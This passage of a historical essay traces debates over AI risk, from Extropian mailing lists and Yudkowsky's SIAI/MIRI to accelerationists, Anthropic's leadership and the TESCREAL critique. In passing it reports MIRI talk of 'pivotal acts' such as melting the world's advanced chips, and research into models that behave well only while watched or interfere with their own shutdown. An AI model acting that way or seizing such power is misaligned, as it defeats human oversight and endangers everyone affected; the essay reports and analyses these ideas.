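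Kokotajlo admitted that governments would probably not listen, but said it was "still good to recommend what would actually be good". Grace had described nearly the opposite habit, in which people dropped the idea of a slowdown because it seemed impossible. The group is also connected to the old blogs through Scott Alexander, one of LessWrong's most popular early writers. His blog published *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which presented the scenario to a wide readership as "a wish list".

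### The case against delay

The promoters' arguments have changed much less. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, started online in 2022 as a mocking reply to effective altruism, the charitable movement that funds much of the research on AI safety. Followers of e/acc believe that faster technological growth is almost always good and that people who try to slow it do harm. In an October 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that deaths AI could have prevented, had it not been held back, were "a form of murder".

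Goertzel had made the same argument in 2010, when he accused a critic of "killing my grandma", and More had used it against Joy ten years before that. Andreessen named Kurzweil as one of his "patron saints", so he could have found the idea in popular books. The accelerationists sound much like Extropians, but there is little evidence that they learned the argument from the list.

Accelerationists quickly attacked *AI 2040* as the work of "doomers", Semafor reported. Kokotajlo replied that his group were "not exactly de-growthers" and wanted the abundance too. Another critic, in *Superintelligence soon*, argued that one absurd premise discredits the whole plan, just as a jury that catches a witness in one lie may ignore the rest of his testimony. That is too harsh on a recommendation, since governments could adopt the useful parts and leave the rest. Yudkowsky's point on SL4 that every added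 detail makes a story less likely would have been a better objection. If a plan needs ten things to go right, and each has a 90 per cent chance, the whole plan has about a 35 per cent chance.

Goertzel's answer to the 2025 book draws directly on debates from the lists. John Clark, a subscriber who remembered being on a mailing list with Goertzel and Yudkowsky in the late 1990s, quoted it that October in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong* (Clark, 2025). Goertzel conceded that nobody can be certain AGI will not cause extinction, but he called the step from that uncertainty to "everybody dies" a "tremendous failure of imagination". He again rejected the argument about minds picked at random, writing that builders will create "mind children" that begin with some version of human values.

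This claim is easier to believe than it was in 2010, because language models learn from so much human writing and can describe human values very well. But it still leaves out the possibility that a machine understands those values and pursues something else. Goertzel was also answering the wrong argument in this passage, since Yudkowsky and Soares base theirs on how companies actually train AI and don't assume that a mind is picked at random.

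More repeated his case in January 2026 in an online debate with Yudkowsky, Sandberg and the futurist Natasha Vita-More, which Voss introduced. According to Mindplex, More said that everyone alive is dying of old age and that AGI could help, so not using it is also a risk. Yudkowsky's opponents preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to his demand for a method that could not fail. Yudkowsky now described Friendly AI as a failed project. He wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it, and said he would consider the treaty a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. The Mindplex reviewer, who openly sides with More, thought the debate was like watching the Extropians list again.

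More's argument can be compared with the ten-year delay in *AI 2040*. At the present rate, about 550 million people die in ten years, a number equal to nearly 7 per cent of the world's population. Suppose, as generously to More as possible, that superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived. The delay would then result in all of those deaths. If only people now alive count, the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 7 percentage points.

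Grace cited a survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10 per cent. Somebody who accepts that figure could reasonably agree with More, because even a delay that removed all the danger might barely justify the deaths from postponed cures, but somebody who believes, as Yudkowsky's book claims, that building superhuman AI would kill everyone could not. Assumptions less favourable to More strengthen the case for delay, since weaker AI would go on improving medicine in the meantime and no cure reaches everybody at once. Counting future generations strengthens it much further. Still, More's argument is a serious one, and people who want a ban seldom say how many deaths they would accept to get it.

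### Companies that warn and build

The leading AI companies now promote and warn in the same documents. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its AI model, Claude. The constitution describes AI as possibly one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls the company's decision to build it anyway "a calculated bet". Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have careful developers in the lead. Yudkowsky once gave the same reason for SIAI's plan to build a Friendly AI, and Altman made the same argument to Musk in 2015.

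Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a fuller case in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", an essay published on his website on 30 November 2026. In the central passage, quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

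Amodei's point about authoritarian states is an old one. In 2000, More warned that relinquishment would leave dangerous technology to the worst people, though there is no evidence that Amodei got the idea from him. Amodei's connection to SIAI and MIRI is much better documented, through his sceptical conversations with Tallinn in 2011 and Yudkowsky in 2013. He defended learned parts to Yudkowsky, and parts of that kind now make up almost all of the systems his company sells.

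Amodei's promise to stop is close to the one Goertzel made to Muehlhauser in 2012. In both cases the builder decides whether the argument against building is good enough. Amodei's promise matters more because his company can build these systems, but he would also lose far more by keeping it. The promise would mean more if he named in advance a test result that would make Anthropic stop.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but thought it asked for much too little. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, which is far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants companies to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. He would have them resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible. Both men want to slow AI down, but they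 disagree about how much time safety needs and whether China would agree to wait.

Companies have also found that safety helps to sell their products. In the message where he quoted Goertzel, Clark praised Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released that week. He reported that it could work on one project for 30 hours, compared with seven for a model released four months earlier, and that it had the lowest rate of misaligned behaviour. In 2002 Goertzel had advertised Novamente by promising that it could start a hard takeoff, and he offered recruits no measure of its safety. Publishing such measures is an improvement, but buyers can easily misread them. If a new model misbehaves half as often per hour but works more than four times as long, each project will contain about twice as many incidents.

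## Did the warnings harm AGI research, or speed it up?

In 2000 More and Bailey feared that frightening the public about new technology would hold research back. In 2023 Sam Altman claimed nearly the opposite about AI, saying that Yudkowsky, its best-known doomsayer, had sped it up. People who work on AI safety often say their field would have started much later, or not at all, without the warnings. All three claims depend on what would have happened if Yudkowsky and the others had kept quiet. Nobody can test that directly, but some of the people who made the important decisions have explained them, and the dates of events rule out a few accounts.

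### Money, talent and standing

No investor is known to have turned down an AGI project because of talk of doom. Such a case, or a good researcher who gave up building AGI for the same reason, would be the best evidence that the warnings hurt AGI projects. The closest known example is Thiel, who funded a good deal of the work of the people giving the warnings and later turned against them. A commenter under *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* called him MIRI's top donor "throughout its history".

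Thiel described his change of heart in a talk to the Oxford Union, which *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) quotes at length. He remembered SIAI as a group that wanted technology to go faster, with a little care. By 2015 he thought it had become "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp", and later he came to see it as Luddite. In September 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, he told an audience that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

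Thiel was complaining about SIAI here, and he did not say that the warnings had kept him from investing in AGI. He backed DeepMind after years of contact with SIAI, and *Thiel on AI and racing with China* describes him as a founding investor in OpenAI too. That post is a partial transcript of an August 2024 podcast, in which he found the frightening story about AI "way more compelling" than the hopeful one and thought the effective altruists were "winning the arguments". So he has invested in two of the companies the warnings were about, and he has also found the warnings persuasive while resenting the people who gave them.

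His memory of the early years also counts against the charge. He told the Oxford Union that around 2003 people had misgivings about biotechnology, rockets and nuclear power that "they did not yet have about AI". He was forgetting Joy. But if he was roughly right about investors, fear cannot explain why Goertzel was so short of money from 2002 to 2004. A better explanation is that AGI already had a bad reputation. Goertzel was advertising for colleagues, without much hope, before Yudkowsky had told anybody to stop.

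The warnings probably diverted some talent from AGI research. One commenter on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* read Yudkowsky's essays around 2011, studied mathematics, and moved to the San Francisco area in 2015 to work on the theory of safe AI. He might otherwise have joined an AGI company, but he might also have become a mathematician and never thought about AI. Few people were diverted, because MIRI could not have paid many on a budget of one or two million dollars a year.

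If the warnings lowered AGI's standing, the damage did not last. In 2010 Goertzel asked for $25 million, and strangers told him they were glad he didn't have it. The web page for *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, a research institute very critical of AGI, mocks Altman for putting the price at $7 trillion, 280,000 times as much. Thiel's example of a technology that fear stopped is nuclear power. He thinks people turned against it because a country with reactors is one step from having bombs, while readers of the transcript blamed American regulators or uranium enrichment. Whatever the reason, the United States ordered hardly any new reactors for decades, and nothing similar has happened to AGI.

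### Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky

In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", as quoted in the newsletter Smoking Robot. He credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us" interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money when hardly anybody respectable took the idea seriously, and playing a part in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman is well placed to say what interested him. But he was also responding to Yudkowsky, who kept telling the public that companies like OpenAI would kill everyone, and the newsletter described his message as retaliation. It suited Altman to suggest that Yudkowsky shared the blame. The two had probably not discussed this in person, because Yudkowsky wrote in December 2022 that, as far as he could remember, they had never met. Any influence he had on Altman must have come through his writing or through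 people who had read it.

"More than anyone else" is much harder to believe, because it puts Yudkowsky ahead of Hinton, whose students' work set off the bidding among the big technology companies, and ahead of everyone who invented the methods those companies use. University researchers did much of that work. Backpropagation, the procedure by which a neural network learns from its errors, and reinforcement learning owed nothing to SL4; Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that academics formalised both.

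The claim about DeepMind's money has the best support, since Yudkowsky did introduce its founders to Thiel. To estimate how much that mattered, suppose there was a 50% chance that they would have found no comparable backer without the introduction, and a 50% chance that this would have delayed AGI by two years. On those invented figures, the introduction brought AGI forward by six months on average. The first figure is probably too high, because Hassabis had already spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and would surely have tried to reach him another way.

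Readers of LessWrong had the same doubt about OpenAI. *The toxoplasma of AGI doom and capabilities*, a 2023 post, argued that predictions of doom and progress in AI feed each other. Its title borrows from an older essay about quarrels that spread because each side enrages the other. One reader thought OpenAI owed something to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* but was not sure of the story that Altman's message implied. Another accepted the story but could not tell whether OpenAI's work had been pivotal, since other people might have done it soon afterwards. Both thought profit had by then become a much stronger motive than anything a doomsayer could supply.

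A third reader joked that when somebody warns that a machine smarter than humans could kill us all, the listener sees a business opportunity, because a machine strong enough to do that "is certainly also strong enough to make us billionaires!" Hassabis's first conversation with Musk went a little like this. Anyone who warns about AGI has to claim that it is possible and would be enormously powerful, which are the two things a promoter most wants people to believe. The listener can accept both claims and ignore the danger.

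Amodei raised this danger as early as 2011, when he said in a conversation with Karnofsky and Tallinn that the things people did to defuse the bomb might be "the ones most likely to set off the bomb". By 2023 safety researchers were asking one another about it. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the interviewer asked which work would most reduce the risk of extinction, and then whether that work could backfire.

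Some readers of the 2023 post thought it unfair to blame the warners. One wrote that you do not blame Einstein's 1905 paper for Hiroshima, or even his letter to President Roosevelt without thinking hard about the alternatives. The same reader mentioned a case in which silence may have helped. Szilard and others persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements on graphite, which showed that it would work in a reactor. German physicists had ruled graphite out after measuring it badly, and they kept struggling with scarce heavy water. But Szilard was hiding a measurement that a rival could use, whereas Yudkowsky was making an argument to everybody who might build AGI, which could do no good unless they heard it.

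### The dispute over SIAI's plan

Wei Dai's charge in 2025 was narrower than Altman's. He objected to the plan that accompanied the warnings, under which SIAI, later MIRI, would build a Friendly AI itself. He did not object to the warnings themselves, since he had urged SIAI in 2004 to spend more on publicising the danger.

He gave five reasons for thinking the plan would have been bad even if making AI safe had turned out to be fairly easy. MIRI was relying on its own untested theories of ethics. A small team could easily miss hidden flaws. Success would have given a few people the power to remake the world. Most of the world would never have agreed to that. Finally, the plan had "predictably inspired others" to start racing too, DeepMind and OpenAI among them, and people who wanted a pause had struggled to get attention or money as a result.

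From the point about hidden flaws, he concluded that no small team could be confident enough to switch its AI on. The plan was pointless if the team was sensible and never did so, and reckless if the team would have gone ahead regardless. This is slightly too neat, since a team that never switches anything on may still learn something other people can use. But MIRI does seem to have ended up in the first situation. It did years of confidential research, decided the work was not succeeding, and stopped.

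Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied because he felt somebody should argue the other side. He described his comment as three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy, and said he had not been around at the time. He thought Wei Dai had conflated Yudkowsky's decision to try to build a Friendly AI with his decision to raise the alarm loudly. He argued that SIAI could have tried to build one without giving talks or introducing people to investors, and that Yudkowsky could have done both at an organization that wasn't trying to build AI.

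Nearly all of Wei Dai's evidence concerns talks and introductions. An article he cited says that Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and that Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel. Legg himself has credited Kurzweil's book with giving him the idea. Byrnes remarked that Yudkowsky did not yet believe in the danger in 2000, so if the talk had the effect the article claims, it did so by promoting AGI, not by warning about it. Some of what Altman attributed to Yudkowsky's warnings may therefore be due to his earlier advocacy, as a young man who wanted the Singularity by 2010.

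Byrnes also doubted that Hassabis founded DeepMind to beat SIAI to AGI. He guessed that Hassabis didn't expect SIAI to build anything powerful, since DeepMind took a completely different technical direction. OpenAI probably wasn't founded to beat SIAI either. When Altman proposed a laboratory to Musk in 2015, he named Google as the rival.

One better piece of evidence for Wei Dai's view is that Legg's 2009 proposal to fund several AGI teams responded directly to SIAI's plan, and within about a year he co-founded DeepMind. So the plan did prompt a future rival to think about how he would do it differently. It probably didn't make him want to build AGI, because he had gone back to university years earlier with that goal.

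Byrnes was more willing to admit that raising the alarm had brought AGI closer, and thought the case for this claim was strong at first sight. The warnings had also helped create the field of alignment. He had mixed feelings about the result but leaned towards speaking out, because people whose lives are at risk ought to know.

The second half of Wei Dai's charge, that the plan crowded out calls for a pause, is even harder to test because it concerns something that didn't happen. Around 2011 he had argued for delaying AI while people used cloning or embryo selection to produce more geniuses, who could then work on the problem. Somebody else was writing a similar proposal, which seemed to be gathering support and then disappeared. Wei Dai thought it would be surprising if Yudkowsky's insistence on building Friendly AI had nothing to do with this, but he admitted that he had no direct evidence.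 Another commenter remembered suggesting that somebody should fund work on human intelligence and being told, wrongly, that MIRI was surely doing that already. A third thought the idea would have struggled anyway, because it "makes your grandma gasp and frown". Byrnes did not think more geniuses would have helped, because most of those alive today do not work on making AI safe, and he expected extra ones to speed up dangerous AI along with everything else.

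The 2003 quarrel with Hibbard supports Wei Dai's view more than any of these recollections do. Hibbard proposed something close to public restraints meant to slow AI, and Yudkowsky's answer was to rely on skilled builders. But Grace found many other reasons why people around her never asked for a slowdown, including distrust of regulators and fear of sounding like Luddites. Those reasons would have applied even if SIAI had never planned to build anything.

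Wei Dai's post originally said that MIRI meant to build a Friendly AI "to take over the world". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed this. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about ten years, and had always understood that they wanted to make progress on alignment, create a public field that could work on it, and help the people who would make the important decisions think more clearly. He saw an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever was going to build powerful AI on how to use it well. After the discussion, Wei Dai changed the phrase to "world-altering".

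The other side had evidence too. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky gave SIAI's reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." A commenter who had been at MIRI recalled talk there of "pivotal acts", single interventions large enough to stop anybody else from building a dangerous AI, such as melting all the world's advanced chips. The commenter suggested using AI to make billions of dollars and was told the act had to be much bigger than that. Habryka replied that recommending such an act is not the same as planning to do it yourself, but he could not rule out that MIRI had planned to.

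Both accounts are probably right about different years. Wei Dai was describing SIAI and MIRI up to about 2013, and Habryka mostly knew MIRI after that. After rereading the old threads, Habryka conceded that people had argued for building AI and against enhancing human intelligence. Enhancement now looked to him like a much better option. The question of who inspired whom depends on the early years. DeepMind's founders started their company when SIAI was still saying openly that it would build a Friendly AI. They could have copied that plan, but nobody has found a statement from any of them that they did.

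### Would there have been a safety field anyway?

Others warned of the danger before SIAI did. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warning that as machines became more capable "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". Good and Minsky had related worries, and Joy published his as a magazine cover story. In forty years, none of these warnings produced a field. Either a warning needs an organization behind it, or there was little to study until machines improved.

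Tallinn's testimony supports the first explanation. He told Karnofsky that SIAI was the first group to alert him to the problem, and that in 2011 he knew of between two and five research groups that took safety seriously, "depending on how you count". The open letter that thousands of people signed came four years after that count. Tallinn later funded some of the institutions that made the subject respectable, including the Puerto Rico conference. The word "alignment" spread largely through MIRI.

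Other evidence favours the second view. The AAAI's 2009 panel included none of the lists' regular writers, and it asked for research on verifying how complex systems behave. Companies that sell chatbots would have needed to make them follow instructions even if nobody had heard of Yudkowsky, because customers will not pay for a program that ignores them. Research on how to do this would have come anyway, probably at about the same time.

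Without the warnings, it is less clear that anyone would have looked for the stranger failures. A company has no commercial reason to test whether its model behaves well only while being watched, or whether it will interfere with its own shutdown, until one of its products does so in public. Yudkowsky and Omohundro described these failures before any machine was capable of them, and people who had read such arguments later designed experiments to look for them. The most likely effect of the warnings was therefore on what the field studies. It is hard to defend the claim that this work would never have been done without them, but part of it would probably have been done later, though nobody can say by how many years.

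The same talks, conferences and introductions may have sped up both AGI and safety research, so judging the warnings means weighing one effect against the other. Suppose that without the warnings, safety research would have started in year 10 and AGI would have arrived in year 30, leaving twenty years to prepare. If the warnings moved the research to year 5 and AGI to year 28, they left twenty-three years. They then did more good than harm, provided every year of preparation is equally useful. But if Karnofsky was right that 2011 was too early to design safety tools, the five years gained at the start may be less useful than the two lost at the end. MIRI's own assessment of its research suggests that the early years were not very useful.

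### Critics from outside the field

Scholars outside these circles have asked how far to trust the resulting field. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe it as a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They argue that its online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions reinforce one another, and that money sped up the process. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to AI safety through a fund that dissolved when his company went bankrupt.

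Their paper opens with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and decides to devote a career to reducing the risk from AI. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company. The example shows, better than Altman did, how concern about the danger can lead a person to work where people are creating it.

The criticism matters most for how much weight outsiders should give to agreement within the field. If five judges are each right 70 per cent of the time about a yes-or-no question, and all five independently say yes, someone who started at even odds should be almost 99 per cent sure. If four of them simply copied the first, that person should be only 70 per cent sure. A field that recruits through its own forums and awards its own prizes may be closer to the second case than the number of people who agree suggests. The shared opinion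 may still be right, and the paper does not try to show otherwise. Physics also has career advice and prizes, but it has experiments that can prove everyone in the field wrong, and until recently AI safety had very few of those.

Timnit Gebru, who founded the institute that mocked Altman's $7 trillion, and the philosopher Émile Torres go much further. In 2024 they argued that promoters and doomsayers belong to one ideology, which they call TESCREAL, for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Jaiswal's summary of their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they see the promised utopia and the threatened apocalypse as two sides of the same ideology, but allow that not everyone who builds AGI shares it. Torres says in a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, that the race to build AGI emerged from this movement, which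 began in the early 1990s and has roots in twentieth-century eugenics.

The early lists support much of this. Many of the promoters and worriers met on the Extropians list, and Yudkowsky was a promoter before he became a worrier. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* borrows the term to explain the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists to readers who might otherwise find it insane, and accepts that both sides are sincere.

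The best-known reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, is by Brennan, a writer sympathetic to the movements. Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions most people would find odd, for example that human minds are not special and that our descendants should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant would likewise notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in voting. But Brennan thinks Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman.

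This is a serious problem for the thesis as a causal explanation. If the same ideology leads Andreessen to call delay murder and Yudkowsky to ask for a worldwide ban, it does not explain why anybody builds AGI, and something else has to account for the difference. Brennan overstates the case in saying that the real disagreement is about facts, such as whether AI might drive humanity extinct within thirty years, and that philosophy hardly matters. Someone who counts the unborn will accept a far longer delay to avoid a small risk than someone who counts only the living, even if the two agree on every fact.

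The charge about eugenics also has some basis. Wei Dai proposed embryo selection to produce geniuses, and a commenter defending the idea in 2025 called it "eugenics". But Dai proposed it for the period while the world held AI back, so in his case the idea that Gebru and Torres find most sinister was paired with slowing AGI down. Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan could not see how anyone would enforce it without threatening force, and Torres condemns that same threat in Yudkowsky's treaty.
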